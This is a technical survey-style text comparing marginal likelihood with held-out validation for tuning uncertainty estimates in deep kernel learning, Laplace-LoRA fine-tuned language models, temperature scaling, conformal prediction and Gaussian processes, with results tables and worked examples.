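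Ober and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that deep kernel learning can overfit the marginal likelihood and predict poorly as a result. In an extreme example, ten inputs have outputs of +1 or −1 assigned at random, five of each, so the inputs don't help predict the outputs. A flexible enough network can map the five +1 inputs to one point in feature space and the five −1 inputs to a distant point. With amplitude 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this model has a log marginal likelihood of 6.6, compared with −14.2 for a model that correctly treats the outputs as independent noise with variance 1. The marginal likelihood is therefore about a billion times higher for the model that memorises the outputs.

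A new input is then mapped to one of the two points, and the Gaussian process predicts about +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Half of the time, the prediction is wrong by 2, or 18 standard deviations. The calculation is exact, so the criterion itself fails. The Occam factor penalises a kernel that allows many different functions, but once training has fixed the features, the kernel allows very few. No term in the formula penalises the search through network weights that found those features.

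Leave-one-out cross-validation misses the problem if it applies the shortcut formulas to the trained network's kernel, because the held-out output has already influenced the features. Each point has four neighbours in the same place with the same output, so the average log predictive score is 1.27, against −1.42 for the honest model. Only data that played no part in training the network would reveal the error.

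The reply of 2025 disputes part of the diagnosis. At the best value of the kernel's amplitude, the data-fit term of the log marginal likelihood always equals −n/2, whatever the other hyperparameters are. This can give the impression that only the complexity penalty drives the network's weights. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* maintains that a balance between fit and complexity still plays a significant role. The algebra supports that. Writing the covariance as a²Ĉ and inserting the best amplitude leaves

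−(n/2) log(yᵀĈ⁻¹y) − ½ log |Ĉ| + constant

A kernel that fits badly needs a larger amplitude, which lowers the first term, so fit still matters. But the random-output example has an excellent fit and a low complexity penalty, so restoring the balance does not protect against it.

Lotfi and colleagues found that when deep kernels had few training examples, tuning them by the marginal likelihood gave worse predictions than tuning them by the conditional version, which scored the last 10% of the data given the first 90%. The gap closed as the data grew. The conditional version also did better when the researchers trained on one task and tested on a related one, such as a different collection of handwritten characters or the head poses of people absent from the training photographs. They attribute the gains to less underfitting.

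### One toy network, sixteen comparisons

Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, compared tuning by marginal likelihood with tuning directly on the NLL, using a small network that learned a noisy sine wave. Grid search tuned only the prior precision, while gradient descent also tuned the noise level. The table gives the NLL for the linearised predictions, with the better result of each pair in bold.

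| Curvature | Grid search, marginal likelihood | Grid search, NLL | Gradient descent, marginal likelihood | Gradient descent, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, last layer only | 1.53 | **1.28** | 0.48 | **0.45** |
| Full, all layers | **0.85** | 1.44 | 0.90 | **0.51** |
| Diagonal | **0.77** | 2.12 | **2.24** | 2.58 |
| Low-rank | **0.94** | 1.38 | 0.51 | **0.50** |

Each criterion won four of the eight comparisons. When Weber and colleagues repeated the test with predictions from sampled weights instead of the linearised network, direct tuning won five of eight. Tuning the noise as well as the precision usually mattered more than the choice of criterion. With uncertainty only in the last layer, tuning the noise too cut the NLL by about two-thirds under either criterion.

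These results come from one toy problem without repeated runs, and some look odd. With diagonal curvature, a grid search to minimize NLL ended at 2.12, while the marginal likelihood gave an NLL of 0.77. An adequate search on representative held-out data should not do so much worse on the metric it minimizes, so either the tuning data differed from the test data or the grid was too coarse. The search method also mattered when ECE was tuned on a validation set for a CIFAR-10 classifier. With diagonal curvature, grid search cut the ECE from 0.076 to 0.028, while gradient descent left it almost unchanged. ECE sorts cases into bins, so its gradient may have been too uninformative for gradient descent.

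Weber and colleagues point out that the marginal likelihood takes less computation because it avoids inverting the curvature matrix and propagating the uncertainty to the outputs. That saving is small when an engineer has already trained a network and needs one precision τ. The software calculates the curvatures aᵢ once, and changing τ changes only the constant added to them, so the engineer can try 20 values without retraining. Validation search on the NLL is then the better choice for a system that flags its own errors, provided there are held-out cases like those it will meet. It evaluates the error bars that users will see, including any errors from the Laplace approximation, whereas the marginal likelihood can favor a precision that suits the approximation's Gaussian but not the network's actual posterior.

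A grid search is infeasible when each of 20 layers has its own precision, so the marginal likelihood is the practical way to tune them. The linear model's minimum is then the right place to evaluate it, unless tuning ran throughout training. It is still worth keeping a few hundred held-out cases to check the resulting error bars, because the marginal likelihood was high for both the yacht result and the memorised random outputs.

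## Fine-tuned language models

Many organisations fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples of their own task, such as sorting complaints or answering multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning tends to make the model overconfident, particularly when there are few examples. A Laplace approximation can correct much of that overconfidence, and because it usually has one prior precision, either criterion can be used to set that value. Two studies, published three years apart, tried both criteria on fine-tuned language models and reached different conclusions about how well the marginal likelihood works.

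### A Gaussian over six million weights instead of seven billion

LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, has about seven billion weights. A Gaussian over all of them needs a covariance matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which no computer can store. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem much smaller. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

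W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so fine-tuning adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The A and B matrices from all the adapted layers make up the adapter, which has about six million weights for LLaMA2-7B.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, put a Gaussian over the adapter's weights and called the method Laplace-LoRA. A full covariance matrix for six million weights would still have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries and take up about 144 terabytes, so they approximated further. They treated each layer separately and built its curvature from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and one describing how the output responds to the layer. For a thin matrix such as A, one is 8 × 8 and the other is 4,096 × 4,096. The larger one would take up as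 much memory as the original weights, so they kept only its main components. The calculation adds 1% to 5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning and about 1% to the time.

Sampling weight settings with a random walk would avoid the Gaussian assumption, but *C-LoRA* (2025) rules it out because it would take too much computation for millions of adapter weights.

A language model answers a multiple-choice question by giving each option a raw score, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities. Laplace-LoRA turns each logit into a Gaussian and averages the resulting probabilities over many draws. If one of two options leads by a logit margin of 4, the plain fine-tuned model gives it a probability of 98%. If the margin has a standard deviation of 4, the averaged probability is about 82%. Lowering the prior precision increases that standard deviation, which reduces the averaged probability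 further.

### Two ways to set the precision, on six tasks

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six sets of common-sense questions. In one version, they trained on all the data for 5,000 steps, then set the precision by 100 steps of gradient ascent on the Laplace evidence. In the other, they held out 20% of the training data, used it to decide when to stop training, and adjusted the precision to lower the NLL on the same held-out questions. The table gives the test NLL.

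| Task | Plain, all the data | Laplace, marginal likelihood | Plain, 80% of the data | Laplace, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 3.15 | 0.60 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 0.88 | 1.64 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande-medium | 1.51 | 0.63 | 2.43 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Winogrande questions have two options, so a model that always gave each option a 50% probability would have an NLL of 0.69. The plain model got 67% of the Winogrande-small questions right, but its NLL was 3.15 because it was nearly certain of many wrong answers. Both versions of Laplace-LoRA removed most of this excess loss.

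Validation tuning had the lower NLL on four tasks and the marginal likelihood on one, and they tied on BoolQ. However, the two versions also differ in how much training data they used and when training stopped. On ARC-Easy, a better stopping point seems to have cut the plain model's NLL from 1.26 to 0.54 before any Laplace approximation. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the tuning criterion. On RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, the two versions differed by at most 0.04 on six text-classification tasks.

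The criteria differed more when Yang and colleagues used a cruder approximation, with the Gaussian only on the adapter weights in the output layer. On Winogrande-medium, the plain model had an NLL of 1.51. The cruder approximation lowered it to 1.45 when tuned with the marginal likelihood and to 0.56 when tuned on validation data. Yang and colleagues found that, in the full version, nearly all the uncertainty in the logits came from the earlier layers, which the cruder version leaves out. The marginal likelihood gave the output layer only the small uncertainty that its own weights warranted, while validation tuning increased that uncertainty until it made up for the missing layers.

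Another variant ignored all interactions between weights. On BoolQ, it raised the ECE from 0.040 to 0.170 with the marginal likelihood, which is worse than doing nothing, but lowered it from 0.074 to 0.029 with validation tuning. On language models, validation tuning compensated for errors in the approximation and the marginal likelihood did not. Weber and colleagues' toy network did not show this pattern.

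### Estimating the prior before fine-tuning

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large once for each combination of task, data size and random seed, then changed only the precision. They also added a third way of choosing the precision, which needs neither held-out data nor a fine-tuned model.

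Their method rests on the fact that fine-tuning changes the weights once, and this single change shifts the model's predictions for every example. Let eₙ be the pretrained model's error on example n, meaning the label (1 or 0) minus the probability that the model gave to a 1. Let gₙ list how sensitive that probability is to each weight in the adapted matrices. If the prior gives every entry of BA a variance q, then for two different examples, on average,

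eₙeₘ ≈ q (gₙ · gₘ)

The dot product gₙ · gₘ is large when one change in the weights would move both predictions in the same direction. Suppose the pretrained model gives two positive reviews probabilities of 60% and 70% of being positive, so its errors are 0.4 and 0.3. If the dot product is 60, this pair gives an estimate for q of 0.4 × 0.3 / 60 = 0.002. One pair is very weak evidence because each label is partly random. This randomness is independent between examples, so it averages out over many pairs, and the method fits a single q to all of them by least squares. With 3,276 training examples, there are over five million pairs.

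If the pretrained model's errors on similar examples lean the same way, a shared change of weights could correct them, and the prior should allow for a large change. If the errors are unrelated, there is little for fine-tuning to correct, and the prior should be narrow. The conversion to a prior precision τ is

τ = α / √(qr)

where r is the rank of the adapter and α is a fixed scaling constant in LoRA. A fourfold increase in q halves the precision. If the estimate of q is negative or zero, the software uses the highest precision allowed, which leaves the plain model almost unchanged. The estimate took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

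The method that Kuśmierczyk and colleagues call prior-predictive matching is a form of empirical Bayes, like maximising the marginal likelihood, because it searches for the prior under which the training labels would be unsurprising. Unlike maximising the marginal likelihood, it works from the pretrained model, so the quality of the fine-tuning can't affect it.

On small simulated networks with a known prior, the formula's estimate of the scale was within 6% of the truth. The simulated classification tasks had 400,000 examples each, though, far more than a typical fine-tuning set. The formula also assumes that fine-tuning changes the predictions only slightly. When the changes are large, the estimated precision is too high and the uncertainty too narrow.

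### Four tasks, from 64 to 4,096 examples

The main experiment used three sentiment tasks, which involve judging whether a film or product review is positive, and AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics. Each task had 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 examples, with three seeds. Validation search used 20% of the examples to choose the precision, and every method trained on the other 80%. The table averages the results over the four tasks.

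| Examples | Measure | Plain | Marginal likelihood | Prior-predictive | Validation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | NLL | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 256 | NLL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 1,024 | NLL | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 4,096 | NLL | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 64 | ECE | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 256 | ECE | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | ECE | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
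| 4,096 | ECE | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Prior-predictive matching had a lower NLL than the plain model in all 46 runs, and a lower NLL than the marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. With 4,096 examples, the marginal likelihood had the lower NLL on both sets of film reviews (0.284 against 0.296 and 0.160 against 0.203).

Validation search was better still, by 0.03 to 0.09 nats (the unit of NLL with natural logarithms). A gap of 0.09 means it typically gave the correct answer about 9% more probability. The comparison slightly favours validation search, since the other methods don't need held-out data and could have trained on all the examples. But going from 256 to 1,024 examples lowered the NLL of prior-predictive matching by 0.07, so a quarter more data would probably lower it by only about 0.01.

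Validation search is less dependable with 64 examples, because only 13 of them are held out. On one set of film reviews it did slightly worse than prior-predictive matching (0.493 against 0.477), and its results varied widely between seeds. Temperature scaling was also unreliable at that size. It lowered the average NLL for the plain model and the marginal likelihood, but raised it for prior-predictive matching from 0.40 to 0.52. If a model gets all 13 held-out cases right, temperature scaling makes it as confident as possible.

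#### Too sure and not sure enough

The plain model was overconfident, while the marginal likelihood chose too low a precision, which made the averaged predictions underconfident. On product reviews with 64 examples, the averaged predictions had 92% accuracy and an ECE of 0.39, which implies an average confidence of about 53%. If every answer below 90% confidence had been sent to a person, nearly all of them would have needed review. With the plain model, the same rule would have let many confident mistakes through.

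For the two-option tasks, most of the error was in the overall scale. With 256 or more examples, temperature scaling brought the marginal likelihood's NLL to about the same level as validation search's, or slightly lower. This did not work on AG News, which has four options. There, averaging over very uncertain logits can also change which option ranks first, and with 64 examples the marginal likelihood cut accuracy from 86% to 40%. Temperature scaling can't recover that accuracy because it doesn't change the order of the options.

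### Weights that training never pulled back

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute the problem to their fine-tuning, which used no weight decay, so the weights were not necessarily at the posterior peak that the Laplace evidence assumes. Antorán and colleagues had found a related problem in image networks.

A classifier with a single weight w shows how this can produce underconfidence. Suppose it has 50 identical training examples with the same label, and w is the logit margin in favour of that label.

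| Training stops at | Plain probability | Curvature | Precision from MacKay's update | Standard deviation of w | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 4 | 98% | 0.88 | 0.059 | 1.0 | 97% |
| w = 10 | 99.995% | 0.002 | 0.004 | 13 | 78% |

Both rows use the same data, but longer training makes the plain model more certain and the Laplace version less certain. Without a penalty, the weight w keeps growing, because every increase improves the fit a little. Near certainty, the likelihood barely changes with w, so its curvature is almost zero and the Occam factor hardly penalises a wide prior. The large weight also favours a wide prior.

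This may also explain part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. They used no weight decay either, but they evaluated the marginal likelihood after only about 30 passes through the smallest data set with their LLaMA2-7B models. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, which is over 6,000 passes when the data set has 64 examples (51 after the split). Their marginal likelihood did best with 4,096 examples, where training made about 100 passes.

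The terminology in this literature makes the problem easy to miss. Yang and colleagues call their fine-tuned weights MAP (maximum a posteriori), meaning the weights that maximize likelihood times prior, but without weight decay they are closer to maximum-likelihood weights. More recent papers use the terms more carefully. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, describes Laplace-LoRA as starting from maximum-likelihood weights, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) treats maximum-likelihood and MAP training as separate baselines.

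Prior-predictive matching gives a precision τ before fine-tuning, so Kuśmierczyk and colleagues could retrain with the matching penalty, (τ/2)‖w‖². The marginal likelihood had previously chosen precisions that were orders of magnitude too low. After retraining, it chose precisions close to the prior-predictive estimate, with similar NLL and calibration. The plain model also became well calibrated, so the precision chosen afterwards mattered much less, and validation search no longer gained from the change in training.

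The penalty reduced accuracy somewhat on the smallest training sets, where it held the adapter close to the pretrained model, but made little difference with about 1,000 examples or more. *HypeLoRA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a RoBERTa model, where freezing the A matrices improved ECE but somewhat reduced accuracy.

These results suggest that for a fine-tuned classifier with a few hundred examples or more, an engineer should hold out a fifth of them and choose the precision by NLL on the held-out examples. They also suggest that with fewer examples, it is safer to train under a prior-predictive penalty and then refine the precision with the marginal likelihood. Applying the marginal likelihood to an adapter trained without a penalty is risky at any dataset size, and riskier the longer the adapter was trained.

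#### Changing the rank

Prior-predictive matching should need only one estimate of q to set the precision for every rank, since τ falls in proportion to 1/√r. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this with 1,024 examples. On AG News, going from rank 4 to rank 64 lowered the estimated precision fourfold, from 3,340 to 835, but the precision with the best validation NLL fell sixteenfold, from 2,512 to 158. The NLL of prior-predictive matching rose from 0.37 to 0.49, while the best achievable NLL stayed near 0.30.

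The mismatch comes from the linearised network that makes the predictions. Under the prior, the variance of the update BA is proportional to 1/(rτ²), so τ must fall as 1/√r to keep it constant. In the linearised network, the variance is proportional to 1/(rτ), so τ must fall as 1/r. Temperature scaling removed the loss at every rank. Without held-out data, the formula is best used only at small ranks.

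### Unfamiliar inputs

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They gave news stories to the sentiment models and film reviews to the news model. The uncertainty score was the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, which is high when different draws of the weights give confident but conflicting answers. The table gives the AUROC, with the left half averaged over the three sentiment tasks.

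| Examples | Sentiment, marginal likelihood | Sentiment, prior-predictive | Sentiment, validation | News, marginal likelihood | News, prior-predictive | News, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

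On the sentiment tasks, prior-predictive matching beat validation search in 30 of 34 runs and the marginal likelihood in all 34. On news, validation search did slightly better than prior-predictive matching at every size. These two methods differ by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so an operator would hardly notice which one set the precision.

The marginal likelihood was the least consistent of the three methods. With 64 or 256 news examples, its AUROC was below 0.5, so film reviews tended to get lower uncertainty scores than news stories, and flagging the most uncertain inputs would have been worse than flagging at random. With 4,096 news examples, its AUROC was 0.95, the best of the three. An engineer who tested it only on the large data set would overestimate how well it works on a small one.

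Yang and colleagues tested a milder kind of unfamiliarity. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then gave it other science questions and exam questions in computing, engineering, law and health. The version tuned on validation data had a lower NLL on all six sets than the version tuned with the marginal likelihood, although the plain model it started from was also better. Neither version was adequate on law, where both got about 37% of the questions right with an ECE of about 0.24, so their average confidence was around 60%. The held-out questions were about elementary science, so they could not show how uncertain the model should be about law.

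### From fixed answers to free text

All these results come from tasks where the model picks one of two to four options. A chatbot or drafting tool instead writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from tens of thousands. *TokUR* (2025) observes that researchers have tested Bayesian language models mainly on simple multiple-choice problems and have hardly explored uncertainty in long answers. It begins to address this gap by perturbing the weights and measuring the uncertainty of each token.

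Too low a precision is probably more harmful in free text. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 98.5%, and the Laplace approximation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every logit. With two options, the averaged probability falls to about 82%. With 50,000 tokens, it falls to just under 50%, because some wrong tokens will get a large boost by chance. The drop in accuracy on AG News, with only four options, may be an early sign of this. Real logit noise is correlated, which would reduce the effect, but the precision would still need to be chosen more carefully.

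The held-out score is also harder to interpret for free text than for classification, because a reference answer can get a low probability even when the model is uncertain only about how to word the fact. Choosing the precision by NLL on reference answers would therefore calibrate uncertainty about both phrasing and facts. To flag false statements, an operator needs held-out answers that someone has marked as right or wrong.

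Kuśmierczyk and colleagues sketch a version of their method for text generation but have not tested it. It treats each token as a classification problem and compares errors only between different sequences. Laplace-LoRA is also slow for text generation. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it has to backpropagate through the model at prediction time to find the covariance of the logits. A classifier does this once per input, but a text generator would have to do it for every token.

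The models in the two comparisons are also small and old by current standards. RoBERTa-large dates from 2019, and the largest model on which Yang and colleagues tried both criteria has seven billion weights. They tested the similarly sized Mistral-7B only with the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood gave the best or tied-best NLL on all six tasks, but it raised the ECE on ARC-Easy from 0.085 to 0.216. Other work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended Bayesian methods to new kinds of model or found new ways to approximate the weights' distribution. For example, *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Laplace-LoRA's curvature approximation, without fine-tuning an adapter, to models that don't write strictly from left to right. An engineer can still run the 20% hold-out test described above on a much larger model, because the test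 depends only on the model's own predictions.

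## Correcting the uncertainty afterwards on held-out data

Many teams leave a finished model's hyperparameters unchanged and correct its stated uncertainty by comparing it with outcomes on held-out cases. This removes an error in the overall scale of the error bars whichever criterion caused it, so the choice between the marginal likelihood and cross-validation matters less. The choice still affects the width of the corrected intervals and which cases people review first.

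### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for a classifier is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017 after observing that the deep networks of the time were overconfident. It divides every logit by a single temperature T, chosen to minimize NLL on held-out cases. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that models trained in a single pass over a large data set are often well calibrated, but that fine-tuning tends to bring overconfidence back.

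Suppose two networks answer the same two-option questions, and for simplicity each has the same confidence in all its answers.

| Network | Stated confidence | Correct answers | NLL before scaling | Fitted T | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.2% | 88% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| B | 92% | 85% | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0.42 |

Network A's confidence corresponds to a logit margin of 4. Dividing the logits by 2 reduces the margin to 2, or 88% confidence, which matches its accuracy. Before scaling, B has the lower NLL, so a validation search would choose it. After scaling, A is better because it gets more answers right.

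Berta and colleagues treat this trade-off in general by splitting the expected loss into two parts. The refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible remapping of the model's outputs, and the calibration error is the rest. Network A's loss of 0.50 consists of 0.37 refinement error and 0.13 calibration error, while network B's loss of 0.45 consists of 0.42 refinement error and 0.03 calibration error. Temperature scaling reduces the calibration error without changing the refinement error. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Berta and colleagues show that the two errors are lowest at different penalties, so a penalty chosen by the uncorrected loss is a compromise that minimizes neither.

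The marginal likelihood is also computed for the model before correction, so it has the same weakness. An engineer who plans to use temperature scaling should choose hyperparameters by the held-out NLL after scaling. Berta and colleagues tested this on 196 tabular data sets, with 30 random hyperparameter settings for each model and split. Choosing the hyperparameters and stopping point by the loss after scaling helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases. Results on smaller data sets were noisier.

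Temperature scaling cannot undo every difference between criteria, as the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large models showed on the four-option news task.

### Split conformal prediction

For numerical predictions, conformal prediction gives intervals a coverage guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. The split version needs n held-out cases that played no part in fitting the model or choosing its hyperparameters. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the steps are:

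1. For each held-out case, compute the standardised error |yᵢ − m(xᵢ)| / s(xᵢ), where m is the prediction and s its reported standard deviation.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For each new case, report the interval m(x) ± q s(x).

A lender with 199 held-out sales who wants 95% coverage takes the 190th smallest error, measured in predicted standard deviations. If that error is 2.6, every interval extends 2.6 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, which makes it about a third wider.

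The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new case's standardised error is then equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190. This argument does not depend on the model. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy planning, describes the coverage as at least the target and almost exactly equal to it. The guarantee no longer holds if the cases seen in use differ from the held-out ones.

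The rank formula also sets a minimum sample size for a finite interval. With 19 held-out cases, the rank for 95% coverage is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q is the largest error. With 18, the rank is 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th error, so the interval must be infinitely wide to keep the guarantee. A team that holds out 20% of 64 examples has 13 cases, and since 14 × 0.95 = 13.3 rounds up to 14, its 95% interval is infinite. With 13 cases, a finite interval can guarantee at most 13/14, or about 93%, coverage. For 99% coverage the minimum is 99 cases. A method that sets the upper and lower ends separately, allowing a 2.5% miss rate at each, needs 39 cases for 95% coverage.

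Having the minimum number of held-out sales does not make the result reliable, because 95% is an average over all the held-out sets the lender might have drawn. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) points out that the coverage from any one set varies around the target. With 19 sales, the coverage is below 90% about 13% of the time. With 199, it has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A lender who wants to be 95% sure the coverage is at least 95% can use the largest error from 59 held-out sales.

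Those sales are then unavailable for fitting. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses the trade-off between training on more data, which makes the predictor more accurate, and holding more out, which makes the coverage more accurate. When data are scarce, the marginal likelihood has an advantage because it needs no held-out cases.

### What one factor leaves unrepaired

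Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all new cases. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this from the stronger requirement that coverage hold for each kind of input.

Suppose a valuation model's standard deviations are right for ordinary homes, which make up 90% of the total, but half as large as they should be for unusual ones. The table assumes Gaussian errors and a large held-out set.

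| Interval | Ordinary homes | Unusual homes | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 1.96 standard deviations | 95% | 67% | 92% |
| Conformal, 2.23 standard deviations | 97% | 73% | 95% |

The overall coverage is now right, but more than a quarter of unusual homes still sell at prices outside their intervals, and the intervals for ordinary homes are wider than necessary.

The lender could run the procedure separately for unusual homes, but it would need at least 19 unusual sales, or about 190 held-out sales in all, and someone would have to decide beforehand which homes count as unusual. Another approach changes the score. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes methods that first model how the spread of outcomes depends on the input, then apply the standard conformal step. A better model of the spread makes coverage more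 even, so the quality of the original error bars matters again.

Multiplying every uncertainty by a single factor also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. For the argon model with fixed hyperparameters, uncertainty tended to be lower where errors were larger, and this would still be true after any such correction. The choice of criterion therefore matters as much as it did without the correction when a fixed share of cases is flagged by uncertainty.

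Dividing by the model's standard deviation in step 1 is therefore important. A conformal method that uses the plain error |y − m| also has guaranteed coverage, but it gives every case an interval of the same width, so the widths don't help in choosing which cases to check. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, warns that even with good scores, conformal prediction tends to give uninformative results when the underlying model is poor.

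### Gaussian processes tuned for coverage

Some Gaussian processes need a correction because no choice of hyperparameters gives good error bars. Pion and Vazquez (2024), in *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction*, fitted a Gaussian process to 150 runs of a two-input test function and tried many random values of its amplitude and length scales. None gave perfect calibration on 1,500 new points, so neither the marginal likelihood nor cross-validation could have found values that did.

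Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, uses full conformal prediction, which needs no held-out data. The method adds the new point to the data with each candidate output in turn and computes every point's leave-one-out error. The interval contains the candidates for which the new point's error is not unusually large compared with the other points' errors. The closed-form leave-one-out formulas make this feasible for a Gaussian process.

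He tested the method on a data set of 209 computer processors, with hyperparameters set by the marginal likelihood. The table gives the results for the squared-exponential kernel, with standardised errors as the score.

| Target miss rate | Misses, Gaussian process | Misses, conformal | Mean width, Gaussian process | Mean width, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.58% | 10.96% | 109 | 110 |
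| 5% | 9.33% | 5.17% | 130 | 165 |
| 1% | 5.55% | 1.05% | 170 | 253 |

The uncorrected 99% intervals missed the true value more than five times as often as they should have. The required correction grows with the confidence level, from about 1% extra width at 90% to 49% at 99%, because the real errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. A multiplier fitted at one level would therefore be wrong at the others.

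Changing the kernel hardly affected the coverage of the conformal intervals, but their mean width at the 99% level ranged from 253 to 317 across five kernels. In a test on artificial data where the model was exactly right, the conformal intervals were about as narrow as the ordinary ones. Split-based alternatives did worse on small data sets. On 167 records of a servo mechanism, one of them held out a quarter of the training data, about 38 cases. A finite 95% interval needs at least 39, so its intervals were infinite.

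The full conformal guarantee requires the method to treat the new case exactly like the old ones. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, explain that tuning the hyperparameters on the old cases only breaks this symmetry, so the guarantee is no longer exact. Setting the hyperparameters on a separate part of the data restores the guarantee but makes predictions less accurate. With 120 runs of a six-input function, the typical error rose from 0.22 to between 0.31 and 0.48, depending on the split. With about 20 runs or more per input, coverage was almost the same with and without the split, so they recommend reusing the data in practice.

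Their main comparison reused the data this way, with 20 runs per input and a Matérn kernel tuned by maximum likelihood. The table gives results for nominal 95% intervals.

| Test function | Inputs | Coverage, Gaussian process | Coverage, full conformal | Conformal width ÷ Gaussian process width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 88% | 93% | 1.59 |
| Rosenbrock | 6 | 91% | 93% | 1.08 |
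| Dixon–Price | 4 | 92% | 93% | 1.06 |
| Ackley | 4 | 93% | 93% | 0.99 |
| Hartmann | 3 | 95% | 94% | 0.99 |
| Branin | 2 | 100% | 96% | 0.60 |

The correction widened intervals that were too narrow, narrowed those that were too wide, and barely changed the rest. An engineer who reruns the simulation wherever the interval is too wide would benefit most on the Branin function, where the original intervals would have led to many needless runs.

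Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, keep the predictions of a Gaussian process fitted by marginal likelihood but choose a second set of hyperparameters for the error bars. This second set makes the error bars as narrow as possible on held-out data while keeping the required coverage. Because the length scales can change, the method can also change which cases have the widest error bars.

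On seven benchmark data sets, their 95% intervals were between a third and just over half as wide as those from a method that rescales the original error bars, with similar calibration error. Their NLL was better on five data sets but worse on two. On the largest, which has over 80,000 records of Facebook comments, their NLL was 3.6, against −1.3 for the rescaling method. A gap that large suggests some outcomes were extremely unlikely under the narrower distributions, which is a serious fault in a system that has to flag its own errors. Their method also used the same held-out points to set both the hyperparameters and the multiplier, so the objection about reused data applies here too.

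*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) proposes a corrected variance that accounts for a kernel with the wrong smoothness. It gave the best interval coverage of the variance estimates compared, but coverage was still well below nominal under severe misspecification.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Tempering corrects the posterior instead of the output. In a power posterior, the analyst raises the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior:

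posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 0.5, 100 observations count as 50, so the posterior is wider. The analyst can choose η by cross-validation, like any other hyperparameter.

The best-known argument for η below 1 comes from Grünwald and van Ommen (2017). They fitted linear regressions that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied from point to point. As the data grew, standard Bayesian inference put its weight on larger and worse models. An average over several wrong models can predict better than any one of them, which raises the marginal likelihood even though each model in the average is poor. Choosing a lower η by predicting the observations in sequence reduced the problem.

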